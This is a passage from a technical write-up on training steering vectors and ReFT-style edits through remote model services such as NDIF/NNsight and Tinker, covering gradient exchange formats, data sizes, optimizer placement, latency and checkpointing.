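The server could avoid the second pass by keeping everything from the first one in memory until the slopes arrive. With 16 texts of 512 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, the residual streams above layer 31 would take about 6 GiB, and the attention and MLP steps would add to that. Other users couldn't use that memory in the meantime, so repeating the forward pass is a sensible choice for a shared service.

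Another solution is to run the user's loss on the server. Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* describes an alpha version of this. The program converts the loss function into a fixed graph of PyTorch operations, and where the server supports it, a single forward and backward pass is enough. But the function receives one text at a time and Tinker adds up the results, which doesn't work for BiPO because its loss compares two texts inside a logistic function.

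For BiPO, changing the return format would be enough. In its gradient, Σ w(r)G(r), only the weights w(r) depend on the comparison between responses, so if the server returned each G(r) separately along with the logprobs, the user could calculate the weights and sum the weighted gradients locally. One backward pass can produce every G(r) because the texts in a batch don't affect each other. For 16 responses at d = 8,192, the server would return 512 KiB instead of 32 KiB, which is worth it to save a forward pass and an exchange with the server.

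### Losses on later activations

The surrogate method works for any quantity the server can compute, not just logprobs. Suppose the server returns the activations zₜ at a later layer, and the user's loss f depends on them. The user computes uₜ = ∂f/∂zₜ, a vector of d slopes for each position, and sends these vectors back. The server then runs a backward pass from

Σ uₜ · zₜ

with the uₜ as constants. This is a vector-Jacobian product in which the user chooses the starting vectors. The call needs three more fields: the target hook point, the positions to read there, and the starting vectors.

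This is enough for the unsupervised objective in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. With q = 1, its slopes are

uₜ = p ‖Dₜ‖^(p−2) Dₜ

where Dₜ is the change at the target layer. For p = 4 this is 4‖Dₜ‖²Dₜ. The user can change p, count only the last few tokens, or add a penalty for resembling earlier vectors, and the server's part of the work stays the same. The user can also add a logprob term to the loss, for instance to discourage gibberish, by having the server start the backward pass from both sums at once.

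Orthogonalized gradient iteration takes even less compute because the user already knows its starting vector, uₖ, before the forward pass. A single call can therefore return both the activations for updating uₖ and the gradient for updating vₖ, without a second forward pass.

Fireworks AI already offers a limited version of this exchange. With one setting, its custom call gives the user's loss function a single hidden state per text instead of logprobs, either the last position's or the average over positions. The documented call has no field for choosing the layer. Averaging also hides some changes. If a vector moves two positions by equal and opposite amounts, the average stays the same, while Mack and Turner's objective counts both changes. Deep causal transcoding averages the changes over positions, so it would lose nothing from the averaging, but it would still need a way to choose the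 layers and add the vectors.

### Emulating ReFT by adding constants

A service that can only add constant vectors is simpler to build and to secure than one that runs arbitrary functions. Suppose it can add a different constant at each position, and returns the hidden states and their gradients there. A user can then train a ReFT edit at a single layer:

1. Fetch the hidden states hₜ at the hook point from a run without the edit.
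2. Compute the edit's change locally. For LoReFT this is cₜ = Rᵀ(Whₜ + b − Rhₜ).
3. Send the changes cₜ. The server adds them, runs the rest of the model and the backward pass, and returns the gradient gₜ at each edited position.
4. Apply the chain rule locally. For LoReFT, this means summing the products of gₜ and hₜ given earlier for R, W and b.

The result is exact because the hidden states hₜ come from the layers below and don't depend on the edit, and the server's gradient gₜ already accounts for everything computed above it. This holds for any number of edited positions, since edits at one layer can't affect each other's inputs. If the training texts are fixed, the hₜ never change, so the user has to fetch them only once.

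Generating text is harder. If the edit applies only to the prompt, the user can compute all the constants beforehand. If it also applies to generated tokens, each constant depends on a token the model has just produced, so the user has to make a separate call for every token.

Training two edits at different layers exposes a more serious problem. Write x for the hidden states at the lower hook point, taken over all positions together. The lower edit E₁ changes them to x′, the layers in between compute y from x′, and the upper edit E₂ changes y to y′:

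x′ = x + E₁(x)

y = T(x′)

y′ = y + E₂(y)

The user can still get the right outputs. They first run the model with the lower constants, fetch y, compute E₂(y), and run the model again with both sets of constants. But the gradient for the lower edit comes out wrong. Let g be the gradient at y′, and let JT and JE be the Jacobians of T and E₂. The correct gradient at x′ is

JTᵀ (g + JEᵀ g)

The service treats the upper change as a constant, so it returns only JTᵀ g. The missing term is

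JTᵀ JEᵀ g

The term JEᵀ g accounts for how the lower edit changes the size and direction of the upper one. For LoReFT, JE = Rᵀ(W − R), so JEᵀ g = (W − R)ᵀRg. When W = R, the edit is a steering vector and the term is zero, so a service that adds constants can train steering vectors at many layers together.

A model with a single hidden number shows how large the error can be. Let x = 1, let the lower edit add b, let the layers between multiply by 3, and let the upper edit subtract half of its input y. Then y = 3(1 + b) and the edited value is y′ = 1.5(1 + b), so the correct slope with respect to b is 1.5. At b = 1, y is 6 and the upper edit subtracts 3. The service receives that 3 as a constant, so it computes 3(1 + b) − 3 and returns a slope of 3, twice the correct value. If the upper edit instead subtracted 2y, the correct slope would be −3 but the service would still return 3, and training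 would move b in the wrong direction.

The user can fix this if the service accepts starting vectors at later layers. After receiving g, they compute JEᵀ g locally, send it back as a starting vector at y, and add the result to the first gradient. With more edits, the user has to repeat this at each edited layer from the top down, after similar exchanges on the way up. *ReFT* recommends starting with edits at all layers, which in Llama 3.1 70B would mean about 80 exchanges in each direction per optimizer step. Multi-layer ReFT therefore requires the edit functions to run on the server.

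### Running the edit on the server

NNsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, lets users write such functions themselves. It records the user's PyTorch operations as a graph and sends it to NDIF, which connects the graph to the model at the named modules and runs the two together. The edit becomes part of the model's computation, so the ordinary backward pass includes the missing term. The user marks which values to return, including gradients if needed. One example in the paper retrieves the hidden states and their gradients at a list of modules in a single remote request. A second example sets the gradient to zero at one layer and doubles it at another.

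A graph like this can cover every field in the call. Indexing selects the positions, the operations define the edit, and the loss is part of the graph. When a model is split across several GPUs, NDIF assembles the complete hidden state before running the user's operations, so the user doesn't have to adapt the edit to the split.

The drawback is that the server runs instructions written by strangers. NDIF allows only approved operations and gives users no direct access to the model's parameters, so that several people can share one copy of the model. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for similar research, runs arbitrary code and has to give each user a separate copy. A service could instead offer a few built-in edits: adding a constant vector, removing a direction, LoReFT and DiReFT. That would cover the methods described here with much less risk, but users couldn't try a new type of edit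 until the service added it.

### The amount of data

The sizes below are for a hidden size of 8,192 and a batch of 16 texts of 512 tokens each. A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a MiB is 1,024 KiB.

| Data | Numbers | Bits each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, or its gradient | 8,192 | 32 | 32 KiB |
| One logprob per token | 8,192 | 32 | 32 KiB |
| Rank-4 LoReFT edit at one layer, or its gradient | 65,540 | 32 | 256 KiB |
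| Rank-4 LoReFT edits at 80 layers, or their gradients | 5,243,200 | 32 | 20 MiB |
| Hidden states at one layer, or their gradients | 67,108,864 | 16 | 128 MiB |

A user training one steering vector that is added at every position needs only the sum of the gradients gₜ. If the server returned every gradient, the user would download 128 MiB to compute a 32 KiB sum, which is 4,096 times more data than necessary. For a LoReFT edit at one layer, the user would also need the 128 MiB of hidden states, but these don't change, so the user could reuse an earlier download.

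Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the effect of sending hidden states over the network by comparing NDIF with Petals, a system that splits a model across volunteers' machines. To change a hidden state with Petals, the user downloads it, edits it locally and sends it back. On a connection of about 60 MB per second, the two systems ran ordinary inference in similar times, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed hidden states. At that speed, 128 MiB takes 2.2 seconds to send one way.

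Summing on the server matters much less when an edit covers few positions. With vectors at four prompt tokens in each of 16 texts, the separate gradients total only 1 MiB. For a rank-4 LoReFT edit, a hidden state and its gradient take 32 KiB per position, so returning both takes less data than returning the 256 KiB parameter gradient if the batch has fewer than eight edited positions. Most of the training runs described earlier edit far more positions than that. The service should sum over positions by default and return the separate values on request.

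The server should compute the sum in 32 bits, even if the model runs in 16. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, adding a number smaller than 1/512 of the running total has no effect, and a sum over 8,192 positions can contain many such numbers. The vector itself needs 32 bits for the same reason. With BiPO's learning rate of 0.0005, a typical Adam step changes a coordinate of 0.5 by a thousandth of its value, and rounding to bfloat16 would erase the change.

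The service also has to state whether the gradient it returns is a sum or a mean. Fireworks AI can divide the gradient by the number of tokens or texts, and warns users not to do this if their loss is already an average. Dividing twice gives long batches too little weight when the number of tokens varies between batches. If the divisor is constant, the second division would have little effect with Adam, which adjusts for the gradient's scale.

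### Requirements by method

Every call in this table also includes the tokens, hook point, position mask and current parameter values. The sizes are for 32-bit gradients summed over positions and texts, with d = 8,192.

| Method | Edit the server applies | Loss information from the user | Returned besides the gradient | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy vector | Constant | Fixed token weights | Nothing essential | 32 KiB |
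| BiPO, or RePS promotion | Constant | New token weights at each step | Logprobs with and without the vector | 32 KiB |
| RePS suppression | Removal of the part of h along v | New token weights at each step | Logprobs with and without the edit | 32 KiB |
| Reinforcement learning of a vector | Constant | Token weights based on rewards | Text generated with the vector | 32 KiB |
| Rank-4 LoReFT or DiReFT, one layer | Function of h, or a separate constant at each position | Fixed token weights | With constants: h and its gradient at each position, in place of the summed gradient | 256 KiB |
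| Rank-4 LoReFT or DiReFT, 80 layers | Functions of h at all layers in one pass | Fixed token weights | Nothing essential | 20 MiB |
| Unsupervised vector | Constant | New starting vectors at the target layer at each step | Activations at the target layer | 32 KiB |
| Deep causal transcoding | Constant | Starting vector uₖ, known before the call | Average activations at the target layer | 32 KiB per vector |

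## Round-trip time and where the optimizer runs

Training a steering vector takes hundreds or thousands of gradient calls, so a short wait at each step can add up to hours. The amount of waiting a user can avoid depends on which machine stores the vector and optimizer state between steps. The user's machine can store them and request only gradients from the server, or the server can store them and apply the updates itself. The user can also send the whole training loop to the server as a program and retrieve the finished vector at the end.

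When each step has to finish before the next one can start, a run of N steps takes

T = N(c + n + q)

Here c is the server's computing time for one step, n is the time to send the request, handle it and return the answer, and q is the time the request waits in a queue behind other users. Suppose c is 0.25 seconds, n is 0.35 seconds and nobody else is using the server, so q is zero. Each step then takes 0.6 seconds and 3,000 steps take 30 minutes, but the server is computing for only 12.5 of those minutes.

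### Measured delays on NDIF

These values are close to those Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured for a 6.7-billion-parameter model. They timed activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They used a batch of 32 sentences, both on their own GPU node and through NDIF.

| Model | Own node (seconds) | NDIF (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.021 | 0.541 | 0.520 |
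| OPT 6.7B | 0.257 | 0.550 | 0.293 |
| OPT 30B | 0.913 | 1.295 | 0.382 |
| OPT 66B | 1.889 | 2.739 | 0.850 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.333 | 0.998 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.992 | 2.369 | 0.377 |

Based on these figures, a request to NDIF adds 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to the computation. The paper describes this overhead as roughly constant across model sizes, which is fair because the NDIF timings for a single model had a spread of around 0.1 seconds. The measurements cover only forward passes. A gradient step also needs a backward pass, so c would be higher, but n should stay about the same if the server returns only a summed gradient.

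The paper also reports that NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. This is true only if loading time is counted, because the patching itself took longer on NDIF at every size. Loading Llama 3.1 70B took 43.6 seconds on the group's own node, while connecting to NDIF, which keeps models loaded, took 0.7 seconds. But a training run loads the model only once, so at an extra 0.377 seconds per call, NDIF would lose its initial advantage after about 114 calls. The reason to use NDIF for a long training run is therefore a lack of local hardware.

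Other users can add far more delay than the network does. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, each requesting the output of a random layer for a short prompt. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled requests one at a time. Response times also became less predictable. If nine requests of 0.25 seconds each are waiting ahead of every training step, q is 2.25 seconds and the 30-minute run takes 2.4 hours.

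### The optimizer on the user's machine

In the simplest arrangement, the user sends the current vector, receives its gradient, applies Adam locally and sends the new vector with the next request. The server doesn't need to store anything about the run between requests. If the connection fails, the user can safely repeat the request, because calculating a gradient changes nothing on the server. The user can apply any update rule, including the AMSGrad optimizer and the rescaling to a fixed length in Mack and Turner's method.

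The drawback is that request t + 1 must contain the vector produced by step t. The user can't calculate that vector until the gradient for step t arrives, so every step takes the full c + n + q.

A user could fill the gap by sending the next batch early with the old vector. The gradient would then be stale, meaning that it belongs to a vector the user has already replaced. Take a single number v with loss ½v², whose slope is v, and use plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. Starting from 8, the exact updates give

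8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, …

If the user always keeps two requests in flight, each update uses the slope from one step earlier, and the values become

8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0.5, …

The second run passes the minimum and oscillates around it with shrinking swings. With a learning rate of 1, exact descent reaches 0 in one step and stays there, while the stale version cycles through 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 forever. On this loss, exact updates converge for any learning rate below 2, but a one-step delay lowers that limit to 1.

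Training with Adam at BiPO's learning rate of 0.0005 would probably tolerate one late step, because the vector barely changes between requests. The risk is greater at the rates of 0.04 and 0.08 used for the AxBench vectors. Either way, the user is no longer running the published algorithm, so if the vector is weak, they have one more possible cause to rule out.

A user can safely overlap requests within a training step. For example, they can split a batch of 32 texts into four requests of eight, send all four with the same vector, and add up the gradients. This helps when the server can process several requests at once, but the user still has to wait for all four before updating the vector.

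### The optimizer on the server

If the server stores the vector and Adam's moving averages, the user only has to identify the vector and send a batch. For BiPO and RePS, the request also needs a field for the multiplier (a random sign in BiPO, a random strength in RePS), because the user no longer multiplies the vector before sending it. The server must also include this multiplier in the gradient.

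The user can submit gradient request 1, update 1, gradient request 2 and update 2 without waiting for any results. As long as the server runs them in the order submitted, it computes gradient 2 with the vector from update 1, so the result is the same as if the user had waited after every step. Thinking Machines documents this ordering for requests from a single Tinker training client.

With enough requests in the queue, the server never sits idle between steps, and on an otherwise empty machine the run takes about

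T = Nc + n

For the example above, that is 12.5 minutes instead of 30. Each request spends 0.6 seconds in transit and computation, while the server finishes one every 0.25 seconds, so one request in reserve isn't quite enough and the user needs three in flight at a time.

Running the optimizer on the server saves time because the client waits on the network less often. For one vector at a hidden size of 8,192, it saves little transfer time. If the optimizer runs on the user's machine, Adam's two averages (64 KiB in total) stay there, and each step sends a 32 KiB vector one way and a 32 KiB gradient the other. This takes about a millisecond at 60 MB per second, or roughly 3 seconds over the whole run. For rank-4 LoReFT at all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the 20 MiB of parameters and 20 MiB of gradients take 0.7 seconds per step to transfer, which adds 35 minutes to a 3,000-step run, so a server-side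 optimizer also saves a lot of traffic.

The user can prepare requests ahead only if they don't depend on results that haven't arrived. Cross-entropy on fixed examples meets this condition. BiPO meets it only if the server computes the loss, because a user who computes it locally needs the current vector's logprobs before sending the slopes. With Tinker's custom call, the user can queue an optimizer step before the local calculation finishes, and the client software keeps the requests in order. If the calculation fails, the client rejects the requests behind it, so the optimizer doesn't run without the gradient. But the user and server still have to exchange logprobs and slopes in every step.

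Reinforcement learning faces a similar obstacle because the model is supposed to generate its training texts with the latest parameters. Tinker lets users generate from a fixed snapshot or from "inflight" weights, which the service replaces while generation continues. According to Thinking Machines, a sampler may keep using the older weights until the new ones reach it. This keeps the hardware busy, but some of the text is generated with outdated weights.

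### Clock cycles in Tinker

Tinker runs the optimizer on its servers, but it doesn't process each request as soon as the request arrives. As Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains, the service assigns each training job to a pool of machines shared by many jobs, often from different customers. The machines work in lockstep. In each round, or clock cycle, they run forward and backward passes and then an optimizer step for all the LoRA adapters whose requests are ready. A request that misses the start of a cycle waits for the next one.

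How many cycles a training step takes depends on when the user submits the requests:

- The user submits the gradient request, waits for the result, and then submits the optimizer step. The gradient runs in cycle N. Its result reaches the user just after cycle N + 1 has begun, so the optimizer step runs in cycle N + 2. Thinking Machines counts this as three cycles.
- The user submits both requests together and waits for the results before sending the next batch. Both run in cycle N, but the next batch misses the start of N + 1. Each training step typically takes two cycles.
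- The user also submits the next batch before the current one finishes. A request is then always ready when a cycle starts, and each step takes one cycle.

The count of three cycles per step may be too low for a long run. According to Thinking Machines, the optimizer's result comes back a little after cycle N + 2 ends. The user's next gradient request would then miss the start of cycle N + 3 and run in N + 4, so the steps would start four cycles apart.

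The length of a cycle matters more than any of the network delays above. Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures*, a documentation page online in December 2025, gives it as about 10 seconds. So does a Thinking Machines demonstration script online in May 2026, which trains a small Llama model for five steps with and without submitting the next batch early and prints how many cycles each version used. According to the newer documentation, which gives no figure in seconds, delays vary with system load, so 10 seconds is only an estimate for late 2026, though the best available.

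At 10 seconds per cycle, a 3,000-step run takes 8.3 hours at one cycle per step, 16.7 hours at two and 25 hours at three. If the most naive code really uses four, it takes 33 hours. Training with a locally computed BiPO loss would have trouble reaching one cycle per step, because the forward pass runs in one cycle, its logprobs come back after the next has started, and the backward pass and optimizer step run in the third. Even well-written code would therefore take two cycles per step if the next forward pass can share a cycle with the previous optimizer step, and three if it can't.

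Thinking Machines chose this design so that customers with small batches or slow training loops don't leave expensive hardware idle. Users pay only for the computation they use, but Thinking Machines says a small batch takes as long per step as a large one. This favors larger batches. BiPO's 3,220-step run on power-seeking used batches of four pairs and would take 8.9 hours at one 10-second cycle per step. With batches of 32, the same number of epochs would take 420 steps, or 70 minutes. The user would probably have to raise the learning rate to compensate for fewer updates, and would need to check that the resulting vector is as strong.

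Thinking Machines also advises users not to put their own time limits and retries around requests. In its example, a text generation request that normally takes a minute can take much longer on a busy day. Cancelling and resubmitting it adds to the load, and if every request in a batch exceeds the limit, the job makes no progress. With any service of this kind, retrying an optimizer step could also apply the update twice, because a user who loses the connection can't tell whether the server has already applied it. Numbering each update lets the server ignore duplicates.

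### Saving the optimizer state

A user who resumes an interrupted run needs Adam's averages as well as the vector. If both averages restart at zero, Adam's correction for the early steps makes the first update

η g / (|g| + ε)

for each coordinate. This is almost exactly η in size, however small or noisy the gradient g is. Later in a run, a coordinate's gradients often point in different directions from batch to batch and partly cancel in the running average m. If they are pure noise and β₁ is 0.9, m is typically 0.23 times the size of a single gradient, and so a normal update is about 0.23η. The first update after a reset is then more than four times as large. A few such steps are harmless early in training, but near the end they can push the vector away from a good solution.

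The checkpoint also has to include Adam's step counter. If the server restored both averages but restarted the counter at 1, the correction would multiply m by 10 and the square root of s by about 32, so the next update would be about a third of its proper size.

Thinking Machines' Tinker has one call that restores a checkpoint with the optimizer state and another that loads only the weights and resets the optimizer. Baseten has a similar pair and recommends the call that restores Adam's averages for "bit-exact resumption". When the optimizer runs on the user's own machine, a checkpoint for a steering vector is a 96 KiB file containing the vector, Adam's two averages and the step counter.

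### Updates the server doesn't offer

Running the optimizer on the server limits the user to the optimizers built into the service. Tinker offers AdamW and Dimuon, and the user chooses one when creating the model. Thinking Machines describes its AdamW as identical to PyTorch's, except that the default weight decay is zero. The user sets the learning rate and weight decay in each optimizer call, so a schedule like BiPO's needs no special support.

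AMSGrad isn't on that list, and neither is any operation on the parameters between steps. A service could offer a few operations to run after each update: rescaling to a given length, removing given directions, or making the rows of a matrix orthonormal. These take little compute, and because they involve no code from the user, they would not create the security problem that arbitrary functions do.

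A hybrid can also work, in which the server keeps the vector and runs Adam, but the user can read or overwrite the vector at any time. Occasional corrections would add little delay, but applying a special rule at every step would again make the user wait for a round trip each time.

### Training without releasing gradients

A server-side optimizer allows a company to offer steering-vector training without ever giving users a gradient. That could matter for closed models, because gradients reveal information about the weights. Suppose the user adds the edit to z, the rescaled stream just before the model computes its logits. The gradient there for a target token y is the average token vector minus u(y). If the user repeats the request with the same text and a different target y′, the average stays the same, and subtracting one gradient from the other gives

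u(y′) − u(y)

This is an exact difference between two rows of the model's output matrix. With enough requests, the user could reconstruct all the rows, apart from a shift common to all. Gradients at lower layers mix the effects of many weights, which makes them harder to interpret, but they still contain information about those weights.

If the service hides the gradient but lets users download the vector before and after an update, they can still recover the gradient under plain gradient descent by dividing the difference by the learning rate. Adam's first update reveals less, because it moves nearly every coordinate by the same amount and so shows little besides the sign of each gradient component. But if users can set a very large ε, Adam's update is nearly proportional to the gradient and this protection disappears.

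A user who can upload vectors and read logprobs can estimate a gradient, slowly, by changing one coordinate at a time. A company that wants to keep gradients secret would therefore have to never let the vector leave its servers, and let users test it only by generating text. Researchers could still study how the steered model behaves, but they could not compare the vector's direction with another one or publish the vector.

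Tinker doesn't go this far, because it lets users export the trained weights. This reveals nothing secret about an open-weight model, since anyone with the hardware can compute the gradients themselves.

### Sending the whole loop as a program

NNsight avoids the repeated exchange by collecting the operations on the model in a graph. The user writes them inside a marked block of Python, and the computation starts only when the block ends. With the option `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where it waits in a queue for the chosen model. The user's computer can check array shapes without loading the model's weights, which catches many errors before they reach the queue.

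One such block normally contains one run of the model. An NNsight session packs several runs into a single request and executes them in order. Later runs can use values from earlier ones on the server, so the user doesn't have to download them and send them back.

*NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, an early forum post by the NNsight team, described fully remote training as a plan. The later main paper, by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, states that NNsight supports parameters and optimizers on the server, and it includes a complete training loop. The example creates a rank-4 LoRA adapter at the last MLP of Llama 3.1 70B, runs 100 copies of a blank prompt in batches of ten, and trains the model to answer "Paris". Each step runs the model, calculates the cross-entropy loss, runs the backward pass and calls AdamW. The adapter's parameters start on the server and come back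 to the user only after the loop finishes.

A steering-vector version would need these steps inside the session:

1. Create the vector and the optimizer on the server.
2. For each batch, run the model with the vector added at the chosen layer and positions.
3. Compute the loss and run the backward pass.
4. Apply the optimizer step and clear the gradient.
5. Rescale the vector or remove other directions from it, if the method requires this.
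6. Save the finished vector for download.

Since the loss is computed on the server with the model, BiPO would not need to exchange logprobs with the client. The unsupervised objective would also work, because the program can read a second layer during the same pass. Any update rule is possible if the server permits its operations.

The documentation therefore supports the claim that an optimizer loop can run remotely, but it is weaker evidence that long runs work well. The "Paris" loop has only ten steps and a very high learning rate of 3, and according to its comments, it prints the weights to show that they change. The paper reports neither its running time nor its final loss. A second example trains a linear map from one layer's output to the next layer's in Llama 3.1 405B, for 50 epochs on five short pieces of text. It sets the width of the map to 4,096, but that model's hidden size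 is 16,384, so the code wouldn't run as printed. Both examples use the library's interface as it was at the time of the paper. Before starting a long session, a user would be wise to train for ten steps on a small model and compare the vector with one trained locally.

Mistakes are also more wasteful in a session. When the optimizer runs on the user's machine, the user can see the loss after every step and stop a run that is going badly. In a session, the program must specify the learning rate, the stopping rule and the response to an error from the start. The printed examples log the loss or the weights during training, so the user can see afterwards where a run went wrong.

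### NDIF's models, users and job times

NDIF is free, and NDIF's *The Fabric* says the service runs on H200 and A40 GPUs at the University of Illinois and is open to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Researchers elsewhere can use the NNsight software on their own hardware, and a university with enough GPUs could set up its own version of the service because the server code is public.

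The choice of models is another constraint. A sign-up page from NDIF lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and an image generator, and NDIF offers to load others on demand. Some models also require permission from their developers. NNsight has to download a model's configuration from Hugging Face before it can send a request, and the download fails if the user lacks that permission.

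*The Fabric* states no maximum job time, but it describes tasks that "may run for as briefly as a fraction of a second", far shorter than a training run. In the version of NDIF that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, requests for a model ran one after another, so a 12-minute session would have blocked everyone else using that model. They planned to batch requests from several users, but a shared service would still have good reason to cap session length.

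A modest cap on session length would add very little time. The user could split 3,000 steps into 30 sessions of 100, with each session returning the vector, Adam's averages and the step counter so that the next can start from them. In the example with 0.25 seconds of computation per step and 0.35 seconds of overhead per request, the whole run takes 12.7 minutes instead of 12.5. A crash would lose at most 100 steps. If the queue adds a minute to each session, the run takes 43 minutes, whereas a one-minute wait at each of 3,000 requests would take more than two days.

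### The 3,000-step run under each arrangement

The table below uses the same run throughout. The times with no clock cycles assume 0.25 seconds of computation per step and 0.35 seconds of overhead per request.

| Arrangement | Waits for results | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer on the user's machine, empty queue | 3,000 | 30 minutes |
| Optimizer on the user's machine, nine requests ahead each time | 3,000 | 2.4 hours |
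| Optimizer on the server, requests prepared ahead, empty queue | None between steps | 12.5 minutes |
| Whole loop in one session, empty queue | 1 | 12.5 minutes |
| 30 sessions of 100 steps, empty queue | 30 | 12.7 minutes |
| 10-second cycles, next batch submitted early | None between steps | 8.3 hours |
| 10-second cycles, gradient and update submitted together | 3,000 | 16.7 hours |
| 10-second cycles, gradient and update submitted separately | 6,000 | 25 hours or more |

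The slowest arrangement takes 120 times as long as the fastest, but moving the optimizer accounts for only a factor of 2.4 (30 minutes versus 12.5). The long times come from sharing a pool whose cycles last 10 seconds regardless of job size. The same cycles would slow down a user-side optimizer just as much, since each step would take at least two cycles. For someone choosing a service, how it schedules small jobs therefore matters more than where it runs Adam.

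The easiest way to reduce network round-trip time is to run the user's program closer to the server. Baseten notes that the Python process that controls its training runs can be on the user's computer or on a remote machine. Renting a small machine in the same region as the GPUs would shorten the trip for each request without any change to the service, but it would not reduce delays from queues or clock cycles.

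### Training many vectors at once

Researchers usually train several vectors, in independent runs that try different layers, learning rates and behaviours. While one vector's gradient is on its way back, the server can work on another vector's request. In the example above, a user-side optimizer leaves the server idle for 0.35 of every 0.6 seconds, so three simultaneous runs are enough to keep it busy. Training ten vectors one after another takes 5 hours, but training them side by side takes about 2 hours and 5 minutes, with no stale gradients.

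The user can also send several vectors in one request, assigning one to each text in the batch. One backward pass then gives a separate gradient for each vector, provided the service accepts a different vector for each text and sums the gradients by vector instead of over the whole batch. For ten vectors at a hidden size of 8,192, the data come to 320 KiB in each direction. GPUs often process one large batch faster than ten small ones. If a pass for all ten vectors takes 1 second instead of 2.5, the ten runs finish in 68 minutes, or less than 7 minutes per vector.

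Doing training runs in parallel helps even more on a service with slow clock cycles. Thinking Machines says a Tinker cycle handles several adapters together, so a second run can use the same 10 seconds as the first. Kirk and colleagues' full search had about 159,000 steps in 16 separate runs. At one 10-second cycle per step, it would take 18 days with the runs done one after another, or 28 hours with all 16 done at once, if the service had room for them. The user would pay for the same amount of computation either way.

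Parallel runs don't help when one vector depends on another, as in Mack and Turner's original method. Their later algorithm trains all the vectors together in about ten iterations. With one exchange per iteration, training 512 vectors would require about ten waits. With two 10-second exchanges per iteration, the waiting would total less than four minutes.

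## What managed adapter-training services let a user train

Thinking Machines, Fireworks AI and Baseten sell the forward passes, backward passes and optimizer steps that a training run needs. But they train LoRA adapters (the matrices A and B), and none documents a way to train a single vector at a chosen layer. The services' losses, outputs and controls differ in ways that matter to a researcher willing to train an adapter instead.

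### The parameters Tinker trains

Several of the other services copy Tinker's API calls. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes Tinker as a service for open-weight models with 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters. The user writes the training loop in Python on an ordinary computer, and Tinker runs the model. It supports LoRA but not full fine-tuning, and users can download the trained weights.

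When creating an adapter, the user picks the model, the rank (32 by default), a random seed and the optimizer. Thinking Machines also provides three switches, all on by default, for training the attention matrices, the MLP matrices and the unembedding (the matrix of token vectors u(y) that produces the logits). Each switch covers the whole model. The call has no field for a layer or for token positions, so a user can't confine the adapter to layer 15 or to the last two tokens of the prompt.

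Thinking Machines' code examples use Qwen3-8B. If Tinker puts an adapter on every weight matrix in the selected parts of that model, the number of trained values is:

| Part of the model | Rank 32 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 30.7 million | 958,464 |
| MLP | 56.6 million | 1,769,472 |
| Unembedding | 5.0 million | 156,032 |
| All three | 92.3 million | 2,883,968 |

A steering vector for the same model has 4,096 parameters. The smallest option in the table, an adapter on the unembedding, is also the least like steering. The unembedding comes after all the layers, so an adapter there changes the logits but not the residual stream for a given text.

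### What forward_backward returns

Tinker's main training call, forward_backward, adds the adapter's gradients to a total on the server, which the next optimizer step uses. The call returns outputs such as logprobs and some metrics, but no gradients or hidden states. The outputs for each text are named arrays, so Thinking Machines could add gradients or hidden states there. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, Thinking Machines also reports how evenly the tokens are spread across the sub-networks.

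A user could recover the adapter's gradient by downloading the weights before and after a suitable optimizer step, but training a steering vector requires a different gradient, the sum of gₜ over positions. For an adapter on the last matrix of an MLP, the gradient for B multiplies each gₜ by that position's Ax before summing.

### The built-in losses

Tinker's supervised loss is weighted cross-entropy. Most of its other built-in losses are for reinforcement learning, where the user sends back text the model generated, the logprob of each token at the time, and an advantage A for each token, which says how much better or worse than average the response was. The basic version, importance sampling, gives each token a loss of

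−A · p/q

where q is the token's probability when the model generated it and p is its probability now. If the weights haven't changed in between, the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the weighted sum of response gradients described earlier, with a weight of −A.

The other versions limit the effect of tokens whose probability has already moved far. Suppose the advantage is 1, the ratio has reached 1.5 and the user has set an upper limit of 1.2. As Baseten explains for its own versions of these losses, PPO replaces the ratio with the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient, while CISPO keeps the gradient of the token's logprob and multiplies it by 1.2. Both losses depend on the model only through its logprobs, so they would work unchanged for a steering vector if Tinker could train one.

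### Uploaded losses and pairs of answers

Tinker's built-in losses treat every text separately, but a client-side custom loss can depend on several texts at once because the user's function receives the logprobs of the whole batch. Thinking Machines recommends it for DPO. The custom loss requires the second forward pass and the extra wait described above. The alpha feature for uploading a loss to the server avoids both, but it runs the function once per text and adds up the results.

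An uploaded loss function can read a text's logprobs and any other numbers the user attached to that text, such as its logprobs under the untrained model. The function can use only PyTorch and Python's math module, and it can't branch on the value of a tensor or refer to tensors defined elsewhere. If the server doesn't support uploaded losses, the client runs the function locally under the same restrictions, still one text at a time.

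A preference loss doesn't fit this form. In the earlier BiPO example, M was 1.5 and the slope for the target's log-probability was −0.018. If the opposite response's log-probability had fallen to −65 instead of −45, M would be 3.5 and the slope −0.003. The target response is the same in both cases, so no function of the target response alone can produce both slopes.

A user could try to get around this by putting both answers into a single text. The function would then receive both sets of logprobs, but the second answer's log-probability would depend on the first answer as well as the question, and DPO needs it to depend on the question alone. Thinking Machines documents no way to stop the second answer from attending to the first.

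Another workaround is available when the two answers are single tokens, such as "yes" and "no". Tinker can return the logprobs of several candidate tokens at the same position, and uploaded losses accept them, so the server can compute an exact preference loss from one text in one pass. This won't help with BiPO's full-length responses.

A user could also change the loss so that it splits into one term per response:

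−log σ(β[ℓ(r_T) − ℓ₀(r_T)]) − log σ(−β[ℓ(r_O) − ℓ₀(r_O)])

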